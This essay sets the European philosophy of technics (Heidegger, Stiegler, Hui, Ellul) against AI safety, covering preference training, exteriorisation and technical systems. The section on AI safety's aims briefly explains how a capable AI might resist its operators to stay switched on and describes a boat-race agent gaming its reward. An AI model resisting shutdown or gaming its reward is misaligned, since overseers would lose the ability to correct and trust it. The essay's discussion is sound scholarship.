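# The philosophy of technics and its critique of AI safety

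## Technics, AI safety and the dispute between them

The philosophy of technics is a line of European thought about tools, machines and recorded memory. Its central claim is that these things not only serve human purposes but also help to shape what human beings are and how the world appears to them. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger provided one of its starting points in the mid-twentieth century, and the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler and his former student Yuk Hui extended it to digital networks. AI safety is a much younger field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. The two have had little direct contact. Few authors in the tradition mention AI safety by name, so the critique consists largely of concepts that later readers have taken from texts on other subjects and applied to AI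 safety.

### The dispute in one case

Suppose a laboratory has a language model that answers questions well but will also explain how to poison a neighbour, and the laboratory wants it to be harmless as well as helpful. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, by the computer scientist Dai, describes the usual method, which is called preference training. The model gives two answers to the same request, a person or another model picks the better one, and the laboratory uses many such choices to adjust what the model produces. When Dai wrote, both OpenAI and Anthropic asked for answers that were helpful, harmless and honest. Anthropic now also publishes a constitution for its model Claude, which an essay in the magazine Naked Punch quotes as a description of the company's "intentions for Claude's values and behavior".

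In one training request, a user asks for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died. Raters choose between a finished letter and a reply with questions about what the father was like and what the user remembers of him. Most would probably pick the finished letter.

A safety researcher asks whether the training worked, for example whether the model still refuses to help a poisoner who claims to be writing a novel. The researcher also asks whether the model has become harmless or has only learned what harmless answers look like. Dai suspects the latter and complains that these techniques produce a chatbot that "sounds good" rather than one that is good.

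A philosopher of technics could accept all these tests and still ask what the designers assumed about human beings. They assumed that raters have preferences before the comparison begins, that a click records those preferences, and that the preferences do not change while people use the product. They also treated the letter as an output to be ranked as better or worse. Writing such a letter badly, and alone, may be part of how a person learns to console anybody, and a choice between two texts does not record that. The laboratory could tell its raters to prefer the answer in which the model asks questions, but it would still be scoring outputs, now against a different account of what is good for people.

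### Technics, technique and technology

"Technics" is a rather old-fashioned English word that translators use for the French *technique* and the German *Technik*. In *Technics and Time, 1*, first published in French in 1994, Stiegler (1998) starts from the Greek *tekhnē*, which covers every domain of skill. It includes cooking, which turns raw material into a product, as well as dance, politeness, rhetoric, and even ordinary speech, which takes skill and produces statements.

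A technique, in the usual sense, is narrower than technics. It is a specialised skill, such as a surgeon's or an architect's, which a person can lack without being any less human. Stiegler thinks this sense is derivative because it makes skill look optional. Technology, strictly, is the study of how techniques develop and form a system, but most people now use the word for machines and methods that incorporate a large part of science.

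In this dispute, "technics" means all human tools, techniques and recorded memory, viewed as shaping humans as well as serving them. It includes flint axes, the alphabet and language models.

The concept is very broad, and Stiegler concedes that the field is hard to delimit. If nearly all human action is a kind of *tekhnē*, we learn little about language models by calling them "technics". The concept is more useful as a challenge to an old assumption. Aristotle held that a natural thing has the source of its movement within itself and that an artefact does not. According to Stiegler, later philosophers therefore analysed artefacts purely as means to ends, with no dynamic of their own, and philosophy "repressed technics as an object of thought".

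Feenberg (2003) gives almost the opposite history in *What Is Philosophy of Technology?*, arguing that the Greeks modelled nature itself on craft. A carpenter has the idea of a table before the table exists, and Plato held that everything in nature likewise has a prior idea. If so, technical making lies at the root of Western philosophy. The two accounts can be reconciled, because a philosopher can use craft as a model for everything without ever asking how craft work affects the people who do it.

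### Three views of technology

Feenberg sorts theories of technology by whether they treat technology as neutral between people's purposes and whether they think people control how it develops. Instrumentalists answer yes to both. They see a tool as a means to whatever end the user chooses, as in the slogan "Guns don't kill people, people kill people". Feenberg says most people hold this view without reflection. He tests it with the case of Japan, whose government after 1868 imported Western technology to serve Eastern values but soon found that the technology seemed to be eroding them. The case is suggestive but not decisive because, as Feenberg acknowledges, scholars still dispute how much of its distinctiveness Japan lost.

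Substantivists answer no to both questions. They hold that technology has a character of its own, devoted to efficiency and power, and that a society which adopts it adopts a way of life. Feenberg compares this to choosing a religion, whereas the instrumentalist thinks of technology as something like money, which can buy anything. He names Heidegger as the most famous substantivist and objects that one must look at humanity from a very great height to miss the difference between efficient weapons and efficient medicines. His own position, which he calls critical theory, is that technologies do embody values but that citizens can choose among designs and so among ways of life. (Determinists fill the remaining place in his scheme: technology is neutral, but it develops by its own laws.)

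Both of Feenberg's questions assume a human being who is already complete and who then either controls tools or loses control of them. The constitutive view questions that assumption. Stiegler rejects the choice between putting the human first and putting technics first, and argues that technicity is part of what humans are. Pavanini's *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity* (2024) names the idea in its title. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) applies a version of it, taken from the Italian philosopher Carlo Sini, to language models. On this account, alphabetic writing, tables and diagrams changed what people could remember, compare and demonstrate, rather than only recording finished thoughts. A language model statistically absorbs an immense archive of human writing in training, and people then interpret, check and use its output. On this view, the exchange is likely to change those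 people too.

Vaccari (2018), in *The Aporia of Technics and the Transcendental Divide*, objects that Stiegler, although he describes humans and tools as arising together, ends by restoring firm divisions between human and animal and between nature and artifice. Another gap matters more for the dispute with AI safety. The premise that technics made humans what they are doesn't imply that a particular device makes them better or worse, so a critic of a language model needs a further premise about what is worth keeping.

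The main figures fall among these views roughly as follows:

- Heidegger (1889–1976) counts as a substantivist on the strength of "The Question Concerning Technology" (1954), although Stiegler finds the beginnings of the constitutive view in his earlier account of how equipment opens up a world.
- André Leroi-Gourhan (1911–1986), a French prehistorian, gave the constitutive view its evidence from human evolution, chiefly in *Gesture and Speech* (1964–65), where he argued that body, brain and tools developed together.
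- Gilbert Simondon (1924–1989) stands between substantivism and the constitutive view: in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958) he gave machines a line of development of their own, but he blamed people's alienation from them largely on a culture that does not understand them.
- Stiegler (1952–2020) worked out the constitutive view at full length from 1994 onwards.
- Hui, in *The Question Concerning Technology in China* (2016), builds on Stiegler but denies that there is a single technics for all humanity, since Chinese technical practice belonged to a moral and cosmic order different from the Greek one.

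### AI safety and its three aims

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about advanced AI as a threat to human existence. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned this concern into a set of engineering problems: how to stop systems from causing side effects, gaming their reward, exploring dangerously and failing in unfamiliar conditions, and how to supervise work too complex for people to check in full. Several branches of research grew out of this. Interpretability researchers study models' inner workings, and AI control researchers look for ways to constrain harmful behaviour. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue what its developers, its users or humanity intend or value.

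The "or" in that definition conceals a good deal of disagreement. Critics often treat AI safety as a single project with one goal, and its advocates encourage this. Dai points, for example, to a career guide by 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the effective altruism movement, that uses "safety" and "alignment" interchangeably. AI safety has at least three aims that need to be distinguished.

One aim of alignment is to make a system do what its user asks and means. Dai quotes a 2018 definition by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, in which the AI "is trying to do what Human (H) wants it to do". In the standard example of failure, researchers trained an agent to maximise its score in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly, crashing into obstacles and collecting points, without finishing the race.

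Another aim is to promote human values. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021) observe in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* that instructions, intentions and preferences can all be misinformed, irrational or unethical, so a system that acts on them faithfully may still do harm. They want AI to embody principles that the people it affects widely endorse. This raises the question of whose values count, which making AI more obedient doesn't answer. The letter of condolence is a small example of how the two aims can conflict, since the finished letter is what the user asked for but may not be good for them.

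The letter is not relevant to the remaining aim, which is to prevent catastrophe or loss of control. Gabriel and Ghazavi set out the argument in steps. Any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very capable system need not share human values. Almost any goal is easier for a system to reach if it stays switched on and gathers resources. Such a system might therefore resist its operators without anyone's malice. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) describes the resulting scenario as human extinction or subjugation, which proponents of the argument want to prevent in advance because they believe nobody could react in time. It also reports that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research.

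A system can meet one of these aims and fail the others. An obedient model will help a poisoner. A model with admirable values might refuse to let anyone switch it off so that it can keep serving them. Engineers might also confine a model safely without giving it any values. *Safety without alignment* (2023) also separates safety from alignment, and considers alignment only one route to safety, and not the best. It proposes basing safety on the system's own skill in logical reasoning, rather than on confinement or training in values, so that the safeguard grows stronger as the system develops. It seeks guarantees with mathematical certainty.

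*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and denies that language models have goals to align. It reclassifies alignment as "constraint engineering" within human institutions, which is a useful corrective for anyone who looks for every solution inside the machine. But an agent that behaves as though it wanted points, like the boat, needs correcting whether or not it has goals. Gabriel and Ghazavi borrow from the philosopher Daniel Dennett the idea that one can best understand some systems by treating them as though they had goals, even if there is no mind behind them.

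### Four charges

Taken together, the concepts of the tradition yield four charges against AI safety:

1. AI safety stays inside enframing, Heidegger's name for the way of seeing in which everything appears as something to order and use.
2. It fixes a picture of the human, because it builds one account of what people are and want into systems that people then live with.
3. It domesticates desire, because in fitting a model's dispositions to a household or a social order it also trains the wants of the people who use the model.
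4. It mistakes the real danger, which lies in how technology already shapes thought and life, more than in a machine that might one day escape control.

The charge of enframing can be traced most clearly to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), a Heideggerian study of machine learning and one of the few such texts to name alignment. The paper argues that values are incommensurable, that encoding them as optimisation targets turns them into resources to maximise, and that anyone who does so has misunderstood what values are. It dismisses alignment as a pseudo-problem and recommends treating the model as equipment, like a hammer that its user stops noticing while working. Engineers would calibrate the model to serve the person who bears responsibility. The argument about values has some force, but the remedy is less convincing, because researchers who work on instruction-following are already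 trying to build a tool that reliably serves its user.

The other three charges are linked to AI safety mostly by inference. Heidegger and Simondon died long before the field existed, and Stiegler died in August 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. The charge about a fixed picture of the human follows from the constitutive view if trained models are now part of the technics that forms people. The charge about desire extends Stiegler's work on how industry organises what consumers want. The charge about danger has a source in Heidegger. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) explains that, for him, the main trouble with technology's dominance is that it limits thinking and what people experience as human beings.

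Other critics reach similar conclusions without drawing on this tradition, and their arguments do not depend on accepting Heidegger. Dai argues that every story of AI catastrophe presupposes a society that has chosen to let algorithms make consequential decisions, and that commercial incentives turn alignment into product development. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) cites the complaint that talk of "misaligned" AI helps developers evade accountability.

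The critic also cannot assume that AI safety rests on the naive view that tools are neutral. Gabriel and Ghazavi state that no technology of scale is value neutral, because each one makes some outcomes likelier and closes off others. They also answer Heidegger by name. Even if he is right that technology draws forth possibilities that people struggle to foresee, they argue, people can still foresee some of them and so bear responsibility for design. A Heideggerian would reply that foresight and design are part of the problem, and at that point the disagreement is no longer about AI in particular.

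The charges also differ in scope. Objections to preference training, whether to its picture of the human or to its effect on desire, do not apply to a researcher who only wants to confine a dangerous system. The charge about danger applies mainly to the effort to prevent catastrophe, and it has force there only if attention to catastrophe crowds out attention to the other danger. Only the charge of enframing would apply to all three aims if it held, because trying to keep a machine under control is also a way of ordering things for use.

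## Stiegler's concept of exteriorisation, applied to AI

The charge that AI safety relies on a fixed picture of the human rests on the premise that people become what they are partly through the things they make. Stiegler's case for this premise depends on exteriorisation, the placing of human capacities and memories in objects outside the body. A flint edge does some of the work of teeth, and a shopping list some of the work of remembering. Stiegler developed the idea from Leroi-Gourhan's work on prehistory. In later writings he often calls it "exosomatisation", a term from the biologist Alfred Lotka.

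### Leroi-Gourhan on the body and its tools

In *Gesture and Speech*, first published in French in 1964–65, Leroi-Gourhan (1993) argued that upright posture came before intelligence, though it is natural to assume that intelligence came first and led to tools. According to Blue Labyrinths' *Man the animal without essence* (2015), the spine of an upright animal enters the skull from below and carries the weight of the head, which leaves room at the top, front and rear of the skull for the brain to grow later. Standing also freed the hands from walking and allowed the face to become shorter. *Leroi-Gourhan's Le Geste et la parole* (2020) reports that he thought the brain's evolution depended entirely on what the structure of the body made possible.

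Primates began using tools once their hands were free. As they worked with sticks, stones and bones, their handiwork became more complex and, according to *Leroi-Gourhan; or, Hands and the Ends of the Human* (2020), some of them developed larger brains in the process. The skull of *Zinjanthropus*, which Mary Leakey found in Tanzania in 1959, mattered a great deal to Leroi-Gourhan. The creature walked upright and had a small brain, and its remains lay among stone tools, which seemed to prove that toolmaking did not require a human brain.

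Pavanini describes how such a process could reinforce itself, drawing on the philosopher Kim Sterelny. Several conditions had to come together before anyone could knap flint. At first, knapping injured fingers and produced many bad tools. Once it became a habit of the group, however, those who were good at it left more offspring, and their descendants were better equipped to knap. Stiegler calls this artificial selection, because the knappers were now partly making the environment that selected them.

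### No complete human before the tool

In *Technics and Time, 1*, Stiegler argues that inner life and outer tools developed together, although the word "exteriorisation" suggests that something was inside first and then moved out. The earliest stone tools changed so slowly, at about the pace of genetic change, that he finds it hard to imagine a human inventor behind them, and easier to think of the human as the thing invented. An inventor needs foresight, which was one of the abilities that toolmaking was still helping to form.

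Stiegler also argues that tools carry memory. An animal's genes do not record what it learns, so that knowledge dies with it. But a worked flint outlasts its maker and preserves something of the movements that shaped it, so a child can acquire experience that it did not inherit biologically. Stiegler calls this inheritance epiphylogenesis, a third kind of memory alongside the genetic memory of a species and the memory in an individual's nervous system.

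Stiegler finds the same thought in a Greek myth that Plato tells in the *Protagoras*. Epimetheus must give every animal some quality, such as fur, speed or claws, but he has none left when he comes to humans. His brother Prometheus therefore steals fire and craft from the gods for them. Stiegler takes the myth to mean that humans have no quality of their own, so nothing is left if their crafts are taken away. On the ordinary reading, craft makes up for a defect in a creature that already exists.

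Lewis argues in *Of a mythical philosophical anthropology* that Stiegler had to use a myth. Stiegler's book combines an account of what must hold for any human being to exist with an account of what happened in prehistory, and Lewis reads him as showing that only a myth can combine the two. This reading is fair, but it implies that fossils cannot correct Stiegler's account the way they could correct an ordinary claim about prehistory.

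### Three ways of retaining a melody

Stiegler took some of his terms for memory from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology. When you hear a melody for the first time, you still hold on to the first four notes as the fifth sounds. Otherwise you would hear separate sounds and no melody. Husserl called this primary retention, and it is part of perception itself. Running through the tune in your head the next day is secondary retention, the recollection of something past. Stiegler calls the memory held in a recording of the tune tertiary retention. It lasts even when nobody is thinking of the tune, and it can reach people who never heard the performance.

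You hear the same record differently the second time. A change of key that surprised you at the first hearing is now expected, and you notice the bass line underneath. Stiegler (2020), in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, explains that primary retention is always a selection, and that the listener's earlier experience supplies the criteria. That experience now includes the first hearing. Replaying the record may also correct your memory. If you remembered a phrase as rising when it falls, you will now remember it as falling. The record, a tertiary retention, has then altered your memory, a secondary retention, and through it the primary retention at your next hearing. It also alters your expectations, which Husserl called protentions.

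*Too Soon / Too Late* (Ross, 2023) describes how sound recording let people discover that the same input can give one person two different experiences. No two live performances are identical, so before recording, listeners could hardly tell a change in the playing from a change in themselves. Ross, who translated much of Stiegler's work into English, gave the paper as a memorial lecture on the third anniversary of Stiegler's death.

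Later writers do not always distinguish the three kinds of retention. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), which applies the scheme to voice-driven AI in offices, defines secondary retention as holding earlier moments in active awareness. That definition is closer to Husserl's primary retention, and it blurs the difference between following a tune as it plays and remembering it later.

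### What Heidegger left out

Stiegler used these distinctions to criticise Heidegger, to whom he owed a good deal. *Being and Time* (1927) describes a person as born into a past that was already there, including a language, customs and ways of making a living. In Heidegger's account, she exists authentically when she faces her own death, which nobody can undergo for her, and takes up some of these inherited possibilities as her own instead of doing what people generally do.

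Stiegler argues that people inherit a past they did not live through, and so cannot remember, through tombs, tools, buildings and texts, and through other people who were themselves formed by such things. So if authentic existence requires an inherited past, it requires recorded memory. Yet Heidegger, in Stiegler's reading, associates instruments and records with the everyday business in which people lose themselves, and gives them no part in authentic time. Stiegler objects that this excludes what makes authentic time possible. In a passage that Ross quotes, he says that nothing can be said about how humans live in time without reference to the memory supports of their epoch.

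A defender of Heidegger could answer that a means of access is not part of what it gives access to. An heir may need spectacles to read a will, but they do not affect what she inherits. Stiegler therefore needs to show that the kind of record affects what people can inherit. His best example is Greek geometry. He argues that alphabetic writing, which spread around the Mediterranean from about 800 BC, made strict demonstration possible because it could preserve a chain of reasoning word for word, so later readers could check each step. He suggests that Chinese characters favoured algebra instead, but admits that he cannot read them and that the matter is a mystery to him. One example and a doubtful comparison do not establish a general law, but they make it plausible that a change in the usual form of records, such as a shift from reading books to questioning a language model, could change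 what people inherit from the past.

### Grammatisation, from letters to tokens

The linguist and philosopher Sylvain Auroux used the word "grammatisation" in his account of how alphabetical writing appeared. Stiegler extends it to every process that breaks a continuous activity into separate units that people or machines can record and reproduce. Speech, for example, is a stream of sound with no gaps between most words, let alone letters. An alphabet represents it with a few dozen signs, and anyone who knows them can reproduce a sentence spoken by someone long dead.

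In the nineteenth century the same thing happened to gestures. Stiegler's example is the machine tool, which repeats movements a craftsman once made by hand. The punched cards of the Jacquard loom are an even clearer example. Each card corresponds to one row of the cloth, and the presence or absence of a hole at each position determines whether a thread rises. A pattern that once depended on people lifting threads in the right order becomes a chain of cards, and any loom of the same type can weave it. Photography and sound recording then did something similar for perception. Stiegler thinks that digital machines extend the process to the analytical work of the mind, and in 2016 he cited AlphaGo, the program that had beaten a champion at Go.

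Stiegler did not live to extend the series to chatbots, but they are its next step. Before a language model processes a text, a program divides it into tokens, which are often smaller than words. Fragments such as "riated" and "wa" can be tokens. In one common method, the program starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair that occurs together most often in a large sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Each token has a number. The model then calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next.

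Tokens differ from letters in two respects that matter here. Letters stand, however roughly, for sounds that speakers can tell apart, and a child can learn them in a year. Frequency in a body of text determines the tokens, and hardly any user ever sees them. They are also units of writing, so that a language model works on speech that the alphabet has already broken up once. Whatever the alphabet left out, such as tone of voice or a pause before an answer, was gone before the training began. (Models that work directly on recorded sound recover some of this, with units of a different kind.)

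### The Shanghai lecture

Stiegler addresses AI most directly in these terms in a lecture he gave in Shanghai on 23 November 2018, which opens with the postulate that "all noetic intelligence is artificial". "Noetic" comes from the Greek word for mind or thought. Stiegler (2018) grants that every form of life is intelligent in the sense that it accomplishes aims, which need not be conscious. Thinking life differs in that it works through artefacts. Knowledge needs supports outside the body to pass from one generation to another, and he lists writing, telescopes, calculating machines and the recording technologies of the culture industries. Each changed how people think. Artificial intelligence continues this series, and it cannot threaten purely natural human thought because, for Stiegler, there has never been any.

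Stiegler was speaking mainly of networked computing on platforms used by some three and a half billion people, which automates much of the management of their behaviour. He worried that the artifice that makes thought possible also makes possible what he called artificial stupidity. An animal without artefacts can fail, and ultimately die of its failure, but it cannot be stupid in this sense because it has not entrusted its knowledge to anything outside itself. People can come to rely on devices that destroy the knowledge they were meant to support, a loss Stiegler calls proletarianisation. One of his smaller examples is software from IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris, which performed the Queen of the Night's aria from *The Magic Flute* with only correct notes. The result was unbearable, so the programmers had to add faults.

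Much of this depends on definitions. If "stupidity" means a loss of knowledge through artefacts, then animals without artefacts are never stupid by definition, and we learn nothing about animals. The claim that particular systems destroy particular kinds of knowledge, however, needs evidence for each system. Stiegler did not think this loss was inevitable. He said that algorithms could serve collective deliberation, but only if people redesigned how these systems organise data.

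The lecture touches on AI safety directly when Stiegler quotes at length the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who complains that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* places intelligence on a single line running from small animals to geniuses. Stiegler largely accepts the complaint and adds that machines that beat humans are the whole point of exteriorisation, since nobody would bother to make a bow or a car that was no quicker than the body. Superhuman performance therefore dates back to tools such as the arrow.

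The comparison with earlier tools such as bows and cars is a good reply to anyone who is alarmed merely because a machine outdoes people at something. But it does not answer the argument that worries safety researchers, which Gabriel and Ghazavi set out without assuming that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. A car is faster than its driver but does not choose the destination, so the history of such tools doesn't show whether engineers can keep control of a system that pursues its own aims.

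### Is a model that writes still a memory?

Stiegler died before chatbots came into wide use, so others have worked out what his concepts imply for them. In *Pharmacologie de l’« intelligence artificielle »*, Alombert (2025) argues that ChatGPT does to the skill of writing and speaking what the machine tool did to manual skill. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* (2024) treats conversational AI as the automation of tertiary retention and contrasts this with interpretation, which it reserves for human readers.

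Stiegler's concept fits a language model less easily than it fits a gramophone record. A record plays back the performance that someone cut into it, whereas a language model usually produces sentences that nobody has written before. The model can repeat some passages from its training text word for word, but it does not store the texts intact. *Beyond Epistemia* describes what it keeps of them as statistical patterns in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

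Stiegler's concept of exteriorisation is broad enough to include language models. He counts a machine tool as holding the craftsman's gesture, even when it cuts metal that no craftsman ever touched. By the same reasoning, a language model retains ways of writing more than particular texts. It lacks the exactness that made the alphabet so important to him. A reader of Euclid can go back to a step and check it, but a model may write well and still attribute to Euclid a theorem he never stated. It therefore preserves habits well but is an unreliable record of events, unless its makers connect it to documents it can quote.

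The distinction matters when a model's output becomes the record. Physicians used to write their own consultation notes. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* argues that when a voice system drafts the note, patterns learned by a machine determine what enters institutional memory. The note may contain a sentence that neither the physician nor the patient thought, but that sentence still goes into the file and will guide the next doctor's attention.

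Philosophers close to Stiegler disagree about whether the machine does more than store and recombine, and Ross sets out three positions. Catherine Malabou has come to believe that machine learning can be creative, and points to new moves in Go. Yuk Hui thinks the old contrast between mechanism and organism no longer fits systems such as ChatGPT, because they feed results back into their own operation and improve how they decide. Anne Alombert and Giuseppe Longo reply that such machines neither learn nor invent. They say that ChatGPT gives different answers to the same request because its programmers built in an element of chance, and that without it the same request would always produce the same answer.

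Ross mostly sides with Alombert and Longo, and he returns to the example of the melody. A person who hears a record twice has two different experiences, without any randomiser, because the first hearing has reorganised her memory. A computer receives data already arranged in a form it can process. Ross concludes that its operations have little or nothing to do with the circuit of primary, secondary and tertiary retention.

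This contrast is weaker than it looks. If a user repeats a question within one conversation, the model also processes the earlier exchange, and that alone may change its answer. Developers also train models further on records of their use. Preformatting is not unique to machines either, since the human ear passes on only certain frequencies. Ross's remaining point is that a tune can come to matter to a listener, who has a life that can go well or badly. Alombert and Longo rely on the same point when they tie learning to the aims of living beings. It may well be true, but it is a claim about meaning, so no new output, such as a new move in Go, could count against it.

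Stiegler settled the question of interpretation in much the same way. *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User* quotes a passage in which he writes that recorded memories open up possibilities but cannot choose between them, however automated they are, because choosing means breaking with automatism. By that definition, an automatic system never chooses, whatever it does. A safety researcher who wants to know whether a system will pick a harmful course of action needs a different definition of choosing.

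### What the fossils can support

The evidence for a link between tools and brains is good. Toth and Schick compare seven periods from 3.25 million years ago to the present and find that three proposed stages in the evolution of the brain appear to coincide with important changes in tools and behaviour. We cannot infer from this correlation which came first. Toolmaking may have favoured larger brains, larger brains may have allowed better tools, or a change of diet may have encouraged both.

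Leroi-Gourhan's favourite example, *Zinjanthropus*, is also weaker evidence than it once was. In 1964, when his book began to appear, Louis Leakey and two colleagues described *Homo habilis*, a larger-brained species from the same gorge, and credited it with the tools. But in 2015 archaeologists reported stone tools from Lomekwi in Kenya that support his view. These tools are about 3.3 million years old, older than any fossil that specialists generally assign to the genus *Homo*.

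If that date is right, there probably never were humans without tools. But there were tools without humans, and there still are, since chimpanzees crack nuts with stones. Toolmaking alone did not make anyone human. Pavanini's version allows for this, because it treats tools as one part of a loop that also needed other conditions. In the Shanghai lecture, Stiegler dates the conditions for thinking intelligence to about three million years ago, but thinking intelligence itself to only some forty thousand years ago, in the age of cave painting. The long interval also suggests that tools were necessary for human thought but far from sufficient. The stronger claim, that nothing could count as human without technics, concerns the concept of a human being, so fossils can illustrate it but cannot prove it.

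The breadth of the word "technics" also risks making the thesis trivial, since Stiegler counts even language, as a social product, among technics. The thesis is more informative when it is tied to the effects of a particular technique. For example, Pavanini points out that cooking changed the human digestive system over many generations, and that mild short-sightedness becomes a handicap only in a society that reads. The idea that functions pass from the body to artefacts is also older than Leroi-Gourhan. Paul Alsberg argued in 1922 that artefacts take over functions from the body and in doing so switch them off. De Stefano, who returns to Alsberg in *Rethinking Alsberg*, now applies this argument to language models. Researchers can test the claim that people lose an ability when they hand it over.

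Using this history to decide which AI to build requires a further premise about what is worth keeping. Stiegler favoured caution because he valued knowledge and diversity, and because he regarded every technical object as a pharmakon, both remedy and poison. Someone who sees no fixed human nature to protect could take the same history as a reason to develop AI faster.

The account of retention bears on how to test a model. Someone who has accepted a model's drafts of condolence letters for a year may come to judge all letters by the standard of those drafts, just as the first hearing of a record shapes the second. A high rating would then partly measure the model's influence on the rater. Developers could check this by asking the same people to compare the same pairs of letters before they start using the product and again some months later.

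### The extended mind

In "The Extended Mind" (1998), a well-known paper in English-language philosophy, Andy Clark and David Chalmers reach a related conclusion without drawing on prehistory. They imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook that he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would call a process part of someone's thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it that when it happens outside. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, because his notebook plays the same role for him as memory does for Inga.

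Clark and Chalmers set four conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He has it constantly at hand, he can consult it easily, he trusts what he finds there, and he accepted each entry in the past, although they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. A file of notes that an AI assistant keeps for its user, and that the user has approved, could meet all four. A new answer from a language model fails the last condition because the user has never seen it before, and it should often fail the condition of trust as well.

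For a designer, the extended-mind argument is in some ways more useful than Stiegler's. A designer can use it to identify which objects count as part of a person's mind and why. It also gives a direct reason for care, because a company that alters or withdraws a system someone relies on in this way may be interfering with that person's mind. The argument would hold even if humans had no evolutionary history with tools.

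"The Extended Mind" takes memory inside the head as its model and compares external things with it. Stiegler would object that Inga, who in the paper's example recalls a museum's address unaided, also depends on artefacts, since a numbered street depends on writing. His concept also covers records that nobody has endorsed or carries around, such as a tune from a shop loudspeaker or an archive compiled by strangers, and includes how these shape what a person notices next. Most of what a language model has absorbed comes from records like these.

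## The idea of a technical system that produces itself

Stiegler's account of exteriorisation describes how tools form people but leaves open what forms the tools. Several philosophers and historians answer that technologies make up a system that develops in its own way, whereas an instrumentalist would say that people design tools for their own purposes. Hui (2024), interviewed in *Yuk Hui*, says that we live in "a gigantic technological system".

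People use the idea of a technical system that produces itself to make three different claims: that technologies depend on one another, that the system grows by its own logic regardless of what people want, and that it now works on its own outputs. None of these claims implies the others. Nineteenth-century railways and steelworks depended on each other, but a parliament could still refuse to authorise a line, and people designed each new locomotive. The difference between the first two claims matters for AI safety because people can still steer an interdependent system, though with more difficulty, but cannot steer one that grows regardless of what they want.

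### Machines that need other machines

The French historian Bertrand Gille made "technical system" a standard term in his *Histoire des techniques* (1978), and Stiegler took it from him. A technical system is a set of technologies so interdependent that each develops mainly in response to the others. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, coal fuelled ironmaking, and iron was used to make engines and rails, which carried more coal. When one part holds back the rest, inventors try to improve it. At Derby station, for example, iron rails sometimes wore out within months. In 1857 the railway tried a steel rail there, and it lasted for years. Gille thought that law, education and the economy also had to fit the technical system of their time.

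Simondon found a similar interdependence inside single machines. In an early engine each part does one job and the designer has to stop it from interfering with its neighbours, while in a mature engine one part does several jobs. The fins on an air-cooled cylinder head carry away heat and also stiffen the metal, so the head can be thinner. Simondon called this process concretisation, and held that it follows technical norms rather than customer demand, but he did not conclude that machines run society. Vaccari (2020), in *Neosubstantivism as Cosmotechnics*, stresses that for Simondon the market often holds machines back by adding superfluous features, and that machines need people much as an orchestra needs a conductor.

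Present-day AI fits Gille's description well. Language models run on chips of a kind first developed for computer graphics, and larger models require larger data centres and more electricity. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) add a financial loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which are then used to make better models. They regard it as self-evident that this already happens within individual AI companies.

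The claim would fail if people could freeze or remove one important technology with little effect on the others. The historian David Edgerton gives some grounds for doubting the claim in *The Shock of the Old* (2006), where he argues that old techniques survive beside new ones for much longer than histories of invention suggest. For example, Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with tanks and more than 600,000 horses. Interdependence can also make a system easier to control. If every large model depends on advanced chips from a few factories, a government that controls the supply of those chips can slow the development of new models.

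### Ellul on growth without a decision

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and theologian, argued that technique is autonomous in *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954. He used "technique" to mean any method that people have rationally worked out to be efficient, so the word covers administration and advertising as well as machinery. Vaccari lists the five features Ellul ascribed to technique: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy.

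Ellul argues that once people have measured two methods and found one more efficient, they no longer really choose between them (automatism). Each improvement makes others possible and causes problems that require more technique, so technique keeps growing through countless small contributions that nobody directs (self-augmentation). Techniques support each other, so a society cannot keep the good ones and drop the bad (monism). They spread to every country and every part of life (universalism). In the end no moral or political standard restrains them (autonomy). Ellul quoted the politician Jacques Soustelle, who had said of the atomic bomb, "Since it was possible, it was necessary."

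The argument is weakest at its first step, because a method is efficient only by some measure, and a hospital and an insurer may rank the same two treatments differently. Measurement settles which method is best only where everyone has to use the same measure, as when armies or companies compete and the loser disappears. In that case competition drives the growth, and the thesis becomes testable, since restraint should last only where rivals cannot punish it. Many countries have banned human cloning, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned child, although Dolly the sheep was born in 1996. A defender of Ellul can say that cloning people offers no competitive advantage. That may be right, but then the autonomy of technique depends on circumstances. If the defender calls every abandoned technique inefficient and every surviving one efficient, no case could count against the thesis.

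Ellul was less fatalistic than his reputation suggests. In a foreword to the American edition, he wrote that a general war, widespread awareness of the danger or intervention by God could change the course of events.

Vaccari argues that everyday phrases such as "Technology will change the way we live" make technology the subject of history and so hide the real forces behind technical change. He quotes the critic Benjamin Noys, who complains that such talk lifts technological objects out of history into "a natural or metaphysical realm". Vaccari's main target is the Singularity, a future point at which, according to the engineer Ray Kurzweil, machine intelligence will surpass and merge with ours, continuing biological evolution. Vaccari thinks this story encourages most people to wait passively, gives entrepreneurs the leading role and conceals a narrow kind of innovation that a few powerful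 people control. He finds it ironic that Silicon Valley turned Ellul's warning into a cheerful fable. He also treats belief in the Singularity as a religion whose creation myth is the idea that humans were born from technics, for which he cites Stiegler.

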